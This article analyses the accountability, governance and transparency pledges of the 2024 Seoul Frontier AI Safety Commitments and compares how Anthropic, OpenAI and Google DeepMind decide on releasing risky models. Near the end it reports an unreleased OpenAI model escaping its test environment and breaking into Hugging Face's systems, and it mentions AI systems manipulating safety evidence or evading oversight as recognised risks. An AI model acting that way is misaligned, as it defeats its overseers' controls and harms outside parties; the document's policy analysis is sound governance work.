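# Internal accountability, governance and transparency pledges in the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

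## What the Seoul commitments are and who signed them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary pledges by AI companies about the severe risks of their most capable models. Sixteen companies made the pledges at the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted, and the two governments announced them on its opening day, 21 May 2024. Four more companies had joined by February 2025.

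The signatories promised to assess the severe risks of their models, to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. They also promised to publish a document explaining how they would do this. The last three of the commitments' eight numbered paragraphs instead cover who inside the company is responsible for the work, what the company tells the public about it, and how outsiders are involved.

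### From Bletchley to Seoul

The pledges grew out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some weeks earlier, the British technology secretary had asked leading AI companies to write down their safety policies. Six published answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, and a seventh, Inflection AI, is also listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One of the nine areas the government asked about was "responsible capability scaling", which meant that a company would state in advance which risks it would watch for, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause. Most of the Seoul commitments expand on that idea.

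At the summit, the governments, including China's, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. In it they encouraged, but did not require, developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities. Six months later, both terms were used as headings for company promises. On the second day of the summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met a group of companies and agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists those present. Nine companies attended, counting Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind as one, and all nine signed in Seoul.

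A few companies had already started writing the kind of document that the Seoul commitments would ask of every signatory. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), that non-profit research group introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September of that year. OpenAI followed later in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, treats these three documents as the inspiration for the Seoul text. The central pledge therefore mostly spread an existing practice from these three companies to the other signatories, most of which had to start from little or nothing.

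### The twenty signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the first sixteen signatories. The government added four more on 7 February 2025 to its official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI.

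| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The same eight paragraphs apply to all the signatories, though their businesses are quite different. Some, like OpenAI and Anthropic, exist mainly to build very large models. Nvidia mostly designs the chips that other companies use to train theirs, Samsung makes electronics, and Magic is a small Californian firm that works on automating coding and research.

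The February additions raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. Several of the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, have still not signed. Those four did sign a separate, domestic pledge with a similar name, the "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that seventeen Chinese companies agreed to it in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance.

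### How the text is built

The document is about two pages long. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which shows the text as it stood in September 2024, with the original sixteen signatories.

The preamble to the commitments contains their only deadline. The companies undertake to develop and deploy their models responsibly and to show how they have done so "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. That summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which gave the first signatories almost nine months. The four newcomers joined the public list three days before it opened. Several signatories missed the deadline, and some had still published nothing when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index of the documents.

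Because the science is still developing, the preamble also lets the companies change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs if they announce the change publicly and give their reasons. A signatory that meets these conditions can therefore weaken its own framework without breaking the commitments.

The commitments then list eight "current best practices" that the signatories say they will follow. They will have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), work toward sharing information, protect unreleased models against thieves and disloyal staff, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They will also help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges. All but the last of these practices have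 close counterparts among the nine areas the UK had asked about before Bletchley.

The eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three "outcomes". Outcome 1 (paragraphs I to V) covers identifying and managing risk, Outcome 2 (paragraph VI) covers accountability, and Outcome 3 (paragraphs VII and VIII) covers transparency.

### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks centre on a company's commitment to take specified actions if a model reaches a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk set in advance.

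Suppose a company worries that its next model could break into the computers that run a city's water supply. Its testers build ten mock waterworks, and the company writes down that the model counts as dangerous if it can break into three of them without expert help. Under paragraph II, signatories commit to setting a threshold like this, explaining how they chose it, and taking advice from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate. They commit to running the tests, before release and where appropriate during training, under paragraph I.

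Now suppose the model gets into four. Under paragraph III, the company should already have described its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse such requests and tightening security around its weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Under paragraph IV, it should also have a procedure for this result. The testers try again with the safeguards in place, and if they still get through, the company does not release the model. The company has also promised not to develop or deploy the model at all if, "in the extreme", no safeguard would reduce the risk enough. Under paragraph V, it promises to keep investing in better tests and safeguards.

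Real thresholds are rarely this precise. One of Anthropic's, as METR quoted it in December 2025, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Whether a model meets that threshold depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they set no standard for how precise a threshold has to be.

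"Threshold" can also refer to either what a model can do or the danger that remains once safeguards are working. The waterworks threshold is of the first kind, so safeguards do not change whether a model meets it, because the model could still break in if they were removed. OpenAI's first framework had a rule of roughly the second kind. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) explains that if a deployed model's capabilities rose above "Medium", the company had to add safeguards that would bring the risk back down to "Medium".

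The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, or the setting in which people will use the model. But paragraph IV, where signatories promise to continue only if "residual risks would stay below the thresholds", makes most sense for a threshold on remaining risk. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Those companies usually add safeguards when a model crosses the threshold, and the decision to stop depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. Someone in the company has to make that judgement, which is one reason the governance paragraphs matter.

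### Paragraphs VI, VII and VIII

In paragraph VI, a single sentence, the companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs. As part of this, they agree to set up internal arrangements for accountability and governance, to keep "continuously reviewing" them, and to give staff the "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for the work. The paragraph does not name specific roles or require a committee.

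In Paragraph VII, signatories promise "public transparency on the implementation of the above", meaning the first six paragraphs, which cover internal governance as well as testing. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would "divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. The company itself judges what is disproportionate. Companies should still share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

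Paragraph VIII commits each company to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of its models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. It doesn't require companies to involve outsiders, so a company that involves none could comply by saying so.

All three paragraphs depend on the earlier ones. For example, a company that set vague thresholds under paragraph II has little to adhere to under paragraph VI or to report under paragraph VII.

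### Definitions, and the word "voluntary"

The pledges cover only "frontier AI", which the signatories define as general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and whose abilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The threshold therefore rises for everyone else each time someone releases a better model. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier AI and so nothing to report. The text gives no figure for computing power or test scores that would settle such an argument.

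A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The text mentions home governments more often than any other outsiders. It says companies should consider their evaluations, seek their input on thresholds, and share with them information that cannot be made public, each time "as appropriate". The US government is the home government of eleven of the twenty companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the text lists only its parent, Google, so on a plain reading the British government, which helped to broker the pledges, is not the home government of any signatory.

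"Severe" has no definition, although the whole document turns on severe risks.

The companies call the commitments "voluntary" in the preamble, and no body is responsible for enforcing them. The Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, noted that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were in a group that had agreed to similar non-binding safeguards with the White House the year before. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments, but wrote in the UK government press release that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

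### What the states signed

The summit produced several documents with similar names. Companies made the Seoul commitments, while governments signed two other texts, both of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The Seoul Declaration of 21 May is a statement on AI cooperation by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. It mentions the company pledges once and does not commit the leaders to supervising the companies. The leaders "note" the pledges, which in diplomatic language signals less support than "welcome", the verb they use in the next paragraph for their own statement on safety science.

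Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The ministers partly clarified what "severe" means by giving examples. A model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. The ministers also hoped to develop proposals on common risk thresholds before the Paris summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would work together on where risks become severe.

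China, home to three of the companies on the list, took part in the ministers' discussions but signed neither text. The United Arab Emirates signed only the ministers' statement.

A second company pledge, the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May, can be confused with the Seoul commitments. Fourteen companies initially joined it, eight of which had also signed the commitments, and the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) includes a promise of "robust internal governance and risk management policies". But it also covers topics such as training, small businesses and equal access to AI, and its signatories did not promise to set thresholds, publish a safety framework or hold back a dangerous model.

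## What the pledge of internal accountability requires

The signatories did not define any of the main terms in paragraph VI, such as "accountability", "continuously reviewing" and "sufficient resources", so how much a company has promised depends on how strictly one reads them.

### Adhering to the first five paragraphs

A company that breaks any of the first five paragraphs also breaks paragraph VI, which is a promise to adhere to them. For example, if the company whose model got into four of the ten mock waterworks released that model without working safeguards, it would break its promise in paragraph IV to hold the model back, and therefore paragraph VI too. A record of each model's test results, the thresholds that applied and the decision that followed would be good evidence of adherence.

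A company that breaks its own safety framework may still be keeping to paragraphs I to V of the Seoul commitments. For example, a company that says in its framework that it will repeat its tests every three months breaks its own rule if it lets five months pass, but paragraph I sets no such interval.

The text of the commitments gives good reason to think that the safety framework should itself cover governance. Paragraph VIII, as AGORA reproduces it, refers to the framework "as described under I-VI", and the mention of VI would be pointless if the framework only had to cover testing and safeguards. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which summarises current thinking on how to write these documents, also lists governance as one of three core areas, alongside assessing risks and reducing them.

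The pledge is less clear about who people are accountable to. Accountability normally means that somebody can demand an explanation and act if it is inadequate. The word "internal" suggests the chief executive or the board of directors, but the signatories did not say so. A company whose safety staff report to the head of product could also claim to have internal accountability.

### Developing and continuously reviewing

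A company could show that it reviews its governance by publishing dated versions of its policy, with a list of changes and the reasons for them. Minutes of the review meetings would be better evidence, though few companies would publish them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* makes the more demanding suggestion that a company should ideally specify in advance the points at which it must update its framework before continuing development or release.

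The signatories set no interval for reviewing their policies, and nobody can literally review a policy continuously. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from 2024 that put major model releases about 110 days apart, so a yearly review would come after about three new models. That seems too slow for thresholds and tests, but it may be enough for governance. The same paper points out that companies rarely change who has the authority to decide, so a check on those arrangements stays valid for longer than a check on a model.

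A company would plainly breach this pledge only if it never reviewed its arrangements. It would come close if its policy still relied on a safety committee it had since dissolved, because anyone who had really reviewed the policy would have noticed.

### Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources

An organisation chart, job descriptions or a statement of who approves each release would be evidence of assigned roles. But the signatories did not promise that the person in charge would be senior, have the power to stop a release, or be someone other than the person who built the model, so a company would clearly break the pledge only if it put nobody in charge.

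The UK government's October 2023 paper on emerging safety processes, published seven months before the Seoul summit, was more specific than paragraph VI. It suggested that boards might sign off a company's policy on scaling up its models, that named individuals might be accountable for key decisions, and that companies might separate the roles within risk management. The paper did not require any of these measures, and paragraph VI includes none of them.

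The pledge to assign "sufficient resources to do so" is ambiguous. "To do so" most naturally refers to adhering to the commitments, which means the resources have to cover everything in the first five paragraphs, such as running tests, building safeguards and protecting weights. A company could also take it to mean only developing and reviewing its governance frameworks, which might require just some legal work and a few meetings.

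As a rough measure under the broader reading, a company has too few resources if it cannot carry out the tests and safeguards it has promised. Useful evidence would include the number of staff, their budget, their computing power, and how many days they have between a model's completion and its release. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* adds the questions of whether these staff have the right skills and whether colleagues with competing interests, such as the product team, can interfere with them. Skipping a promised test because nobody was free to run it would be a breach, but outsiders would rarely find out.

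### A weak reading and a strong one

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, names its existing chief technology officer as the person responsible for its safety framework. Ten months later she reviews the policy once and changes nothing. Larkfield doesn't publish how many people work on safety, and nobody there has compared that number with the work the framework requires.

| Wording in paragraph VI | Weak reading | Strong reading |
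|---|---|---|
| "roles, responsibilities" | Pass: an executive has the job | Fail: she also runs the teams that build the models, so she judges her own work |
| "continuously reviewing" | Pass: she has reviewed the policy | Fail: there was one review, and nothing will prompt the next |
| "sufficient resources" | Pass: Larkfield believes it has enough staff | Fail: Larkfield has never worked out how many it needs |
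| "internal accountability" | Pass: she answers to the chief executive | Fail: nobody independent checks what she tells him |

Strictly speaking, Larkfield's silence about staffing falls under paragraph VII, which covers what companies tell the public. A company could satisfy paragraph VI in private, for example by showing its board how many testers the framework needs and how many the company employs, but Larkfield could not do that either.

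The strong reading fits the purpose of the pledge better, although the wording also allows the weak one and no one has the authority to impose the strong one. According to the heading above paragraph VI, companies "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely, which is difficult to reconcile with a single executive setting the thresholds, running the tests and interpreting the results.

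### The three lines model

Banks and airlines have much longer experience than AI companies in deciding who should check whom. Many use the three lines model, or "three lines of defence", which assigns every role in managing a risk to one of three groups.

- The first line consists of the people who create a risk in the course of their work, and who own it.
- The second line advises them, monitors them and challenges their decisions.
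- The third line is internal audit, whose staff are independent of both groups and report to the board.

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes how an AI company could use the three lines of defense model. In the first line, research leads and product managers would be responsible for the risks of their own projects, and executives such as the chief technology officer would have final responsibility. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes the other two lines. The second is a risk team under a chief risk officer, possibly with legal, security and technical safety staff, and the third is an audit team under a chief audit executive.

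In the waterworks case, the first line would run the tests and propose what to do about the result. The second line would ask whether the ten mock waterworks resemble real ones, and whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. Some months later, the third line would check whether the person who was supposed to decide had received the result and followed the procedure.

Reporting lines matter as much as the jobs. In the 2025 profile, the first line reports to the chief executive, while the second and third lines have their own routes to the board. At Larkfield, the chief technology officer is the first line and, in effect, the second, and there is no third. If she plays down a bad result to meet a deadline, the board has no other way to hear about it.

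According to Gomez and colleagues, the third line could audit an AI company's models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or its governance, which includes the checks before a release and the rules for overriding them. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and the least likely to delay a release, because auditors already know how to do them and need little specialist AI knowledge. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Auditors who see more technical information can give better assurance, but every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies complied with their safety frameworks.

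The three lines model is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who had heard of the model said that their organisation followed it. He found no good studies of whether it reduces risk, though there is some evidence for internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. The model also did not prevent some past scandals, although the companies involved may have applied it badly.

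Critics of the three lines model point out that companies have often rewarded people in the first line for profit rather than caution. The second line may lack the expertise to challenge the first, or may see only what the first line chooses to show it. Having three groups in charge can also create a false sense of security if each relies on the others to catch the problem. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but does not think they are reasons to reject the model, and he argues that the result depends mostly on how a company implements it. A company that passes the strong reading has therefore adopted what other industries regard as good practice, but this does not prove that its decisions will be good.

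### Boards and risk culture

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) take a wider view of risk governance and treat it as a separate part of managing AI risk. They argue that this is warranted partly because the AI industry has little regulation and little experience of managing risk. They also found that existing safety frameworks mostly ignored the risk management literature and departed from its norms without clear justification.

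Their scheme has six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, board oversight, audit, and external transparency. Several of these overlap with the three lines. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager responsible for it. A chief risk officer runs the process but does not own any of the risks. These roles are separate because anyone who has to launch a product on time will be tempted to underrate its dangers.

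The board matters because it is the only body that oversees senior management, and it can take a longer view than executives preparing a launch. In most listed companies, internal auditors report to a board committee responsible for audit or risk, so that the managers they criticise cannot easily silence them. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can end up being done only for show.

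Risk culture, the attitudes and habits that determine how people throughout a company deal with risk, is the hardest of the six to put in a pledge. An engineer several levels below the executives may be the first to notice that a test is unreliable. If she expects trouble for saying so, or if each manager above her passes on only the good news, the leadership will underestimate the risk even with every position on the organisation chart filled. Anonymous reporting is one remedy, but the Seoul commitments do not include it.

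Applying this standard to paragraph VI makes the strong reading more concrete. "Roles" would mean that separate people own, challenge and audit each risk, and "accountability" would mean that the board hears from all of them. The standard does not give a number for "sufficient resources", and no general standard could, because the amount depends on what the company has promised to do.

### The industry's looser wording

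The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, asks for much less. Its six members at the end of 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which signed the commitments. The forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out what the members had provisionally agreed a safety framework should contain.

The brief is firmer on thresholds than on governance. Frameworks "should define clear capability or risk thresholds" and give a rationale for them. They "may list" the company's measures for ensuring internal compliance, but only "to the extent feasible" and where other documents do not already cover them. They should also describe, "as appropriate", how people inside and outside the company oversee the framework. The governance section does not mention staffing, budgets or who may stop a release.

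The brief is more precise than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because it recommends that companies explain how they will update their frameworks, including any events that would trigger an update and any special approvals an update would need. Larkfield would have a little more to do to meet this recommendation, but it could follow most of the guidance on governance without changing anything.

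The Forum presented the brief as preliminary and said it would publish more on governance later. The difference in wording is still significant, because the brief links its governance component to paragraphs VI, VII and VIII. The signatories had promised to assign roles and sufficient resources, and they did not qualify that promise with "may" or "to the extent feasible".

### Whether the pledge should have been more precise

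Vague wording is defensible partly because the science is young. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) describes existing international risk standards as often abstract, not designed for frontier AI and slow to change. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly found little stable scientific consensus and noted that most AI-specific standards were written when AI systems did only narrow tasks. If the signatories had committed to a detailed method in May 2024, they might well have chosen the wrong one.

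This is a better argument for vague thresholds than for vague governance. Ziosi and colleagues left governance out of their review to keep it manageable, so the unsolved problems they list mostly concern how to find, measure and reduce risks. A company does not need new science to decide who can stop a release. Nobody has shown that the three lines model works in AI companies. That would be a reason not to make the model compulsory, but it isn't much of a reason to avoid saying who is accountable to whom.

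The signatories also differ greatly in size. A separate audit department is normal for a company as large as Samsung but would be strange to demand of a small firm like Magic. And the pledge had to suit companies from several legal and political systems. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that having so many leading companies from so many parts of the globe agree to the same commitments was a "world first". A stricter text might have attracted fewer of them. But Sunak also said that the commitments would "ensure" accountability, which is not true on the weak reading of paragraph VI.

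The main argument against vague pledges is that nobody can check them, and the best evidence for this comes from the earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies made eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the sixteen companies had kept them.

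One study scored sixteen companies on eight commitments to the White House. The White House had not said what would count as keeping them, so the study broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores across the companies. The evidence for each score came from what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team then discussed their disagreements.

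The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct, because a zero on an indicator means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any.

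The scorers' disagreements reveal more about the commitments' wording than the average scores do. The two scorers gave the same answer 75.6% of the time, roughly midway between perfect agreement and the 50% or so expected if both had answered at random, saying yes about half the time. Wang and colleagues regard this as substantial agreement, but they also name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disputes. The scorers disagreed even though they had written the criteria themselves and were reading the same kinds of documents. The paper also gives two different averages for the commitment on protecting model weights, 17% and about 23%, apparently because Palantir has a zero in one place and full marks in another.

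One indicator comes close to the "sufficient resources" of paragraph VI. The companies had told the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of their products. To earn the point, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so, although OpenAI scored highest overall. They got the point because their teams took part in checks before a launch and could block malicious users, not because of their staffing or money.

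Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary pledges give companies useful flexibility to try different approaches and to use the same one in several countries. They argue that a pledge can be flexible about the method and still be clear about its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Details too long for a public announcement can go in an appendix. They also agree that identical pledges suit different companies badly, and propose tailoring them to each company or type of business.

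In paragraph VI, the signatories could have promised to publish the title of the person who can stop a release, the date of the last governance review and the number of people who work on the safety framework. Samsung and Magic could both do that without adopting the same structure. Some companies might object that staff numbers would help their rivals, but publishing a rough range would address most of that concern. Larkfield could comply by publishing its chief technology officer's title, the date of its only review and its small staff count. This would not improve its governance, but its customers and its home government could see how weak it was.

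## Who decides on safety inside the companies

All twelve of the safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had provisions on accountability, but some companies reveal much more than others about who makes the decisions. Anthropic lists the duties of a single officer, while Google has several councils and leaves unclear which could stop a release. The arrangements also change often. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies published in July by the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

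The easiest way to compare the companies is to follow the same decision through several of them. Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its tests suggest that people with basic scientific training could use it to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for roughly this ability. Someone must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

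### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the central figure is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks that major contracts fit the policy, interprets the policy where it is unclear, proposes changes to it and oversees the resources for carrying it out.

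The company explains its reasoning in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers how dangerous its models are, how well the safeguards work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A report on the hypothetical model would go through four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
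3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect a majority of its board.

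Anthropic's board and the Trust normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The company has not promised to delay a release until the board and the Trust have read the report.

As an exception, both the board and the Trust have to approve the report if what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to release a model. In such an analysis, the company might argue that the release would add little danger because competitors already offer models that would be just as useful to a terrorist. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the exception more broadly, as covering any decision that rests partly on such an argument.

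The extra check is sensible, since a company could use its competitors' carelessness to justify almost anything. But the policy does not specify who judges whether this argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

Anthropic does not have to wait for the next Risk Report to release a model. If the hypothetical model were much more capable than earlier ones and came out between two reports, Anthropic would have to publish a separate analysis of its risks. The policy is unclear on whether the four steps apply to such an analysis. The officer would still have to approve the release, but the board might not receive the critical comments from colleagues until later, if at all.

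The policy also does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Both have to approve a Risk Report, so either could presumably delay it by refusing. But an ordinary employee who refused the chief executive would be in a weak position, and the policy has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer. It also allows the officer to hold another job. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to pressure than most employees, but a senior scientist who checks the company's research has some of the same conflict of interest as the chief technology officer of Larkfield.

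Anthropic promises to review regularly how it carries out the policy, but it doesn't promise that the reviewers will be independent of the people whose work they check, so these reviews may fall short of an internal audit. About once a year, it also has outsiders check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

The chief executive and the officer depend on the evidence in the draft, however good the procedure is. One part of the February 2026 report assessed how far Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because the models had become too capable for most of its tests. People who use a model every day are well placed to judge it, but the sample was small and everyone in it worked for Anthropic, which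 wanted to continue.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of one of its risk assessments. Claude may well spot errors that people miss, but it can't count as an independent adviser, because the assessment concerns whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes, and the policy lists AI systems manipulating safety evidence as a danger.

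### OpenAI

OpenAI has a formal advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group, between the people who run the tests and the person who decides. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes it as a group of leaders from across the company who oversee the framework.

Staff would first set out the evidence on what the hypothetical model can do. The group would then consider whether the model had reached the "High" threshold, which for biology covers giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If it had, staff would document the safeguards, and the group would judge whether they reduced the risk enough. Its recommendation could range from approving the release to asking for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

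The group's advice then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept or reject the advice. It can also decide without the group's involvement, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its opinion.

The group does have one power of its own. Under the 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, the group "reviews and approves" the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI bases its thresholds on these accounts, so the group can influence which abilities count as dangerous long before anyone proposes a release. It has less power once a particular product is awaiting release.

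The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board would oversee major launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can demand information and review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. So at least three parties could stop the hypothetical model (the chief executive, the committee and the board), but they don't include the people who have looked most closely at the evidence.

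### Whether leaders should be able to overrule their advisers

The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Chief executives have to worry about revenue and about competitors who may launch first, and a safety group is there partly to resist that pressure. If the chief executive can override the group, it can resist only as much as the chief executive allows.

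But the three lines model also leaves decisions with the managers responsible for the risk. If an advisory group could forbid a release, it would become the decision-maker, and the company would need someone else to challenge its decisions. Leaders may also have to act before a committee can meet, for example to withdraw a model that criminals are already using.

That argument justifies letting leaders decide, but not letting them overrule their advisers quietly. A company could let the chief executive reject the group's advice if the board receives both the advice and the reasons for rejecting it. Anthropic comes close to this for Risk Reports, because the chief executive and the officer must pass on the internal comments, including those they disagreed with. OpenAI's committee can ask for information, but this power is much less useful if its members do not know there was a disagreement.

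### The release of Astra

OpenAI faced a real test of its arrangements in August 2026, when it was evaluating Astra, its next flagship model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. The company wrote that a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments "have led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule this out. "Us" could mean the advisory group, the leadership or both.

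OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the "High" threshold, and also during development at the "Critical" threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives both events as background to changes in OpenAI's safety practices, which included starting to rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

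On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to release Astra soon but at first let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI released the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

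The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company stopped valuable work after a test result and limited the product it released. These actions are better evidence of the framework's effect than anything written in it. They are weaker evidence of the Safety Advisory Group's influence, because a chief executive worried about another break-in might have done the same without any advice. Outsiders can only tell whether the group made a difference if they know what it recommended and whether the leadership followed it.

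Astra met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released it within weeks because it considered the new safeguards sufficient. The decision to release it therefore depended more on who judged those safeguards than on the threshold.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind would make the hypothetical decision in a similar way. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, including one for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. If the model reached that level, staff would prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the model safe enough to release. The company could make the model generally available only after an appropriate governance body found the argument adequate.

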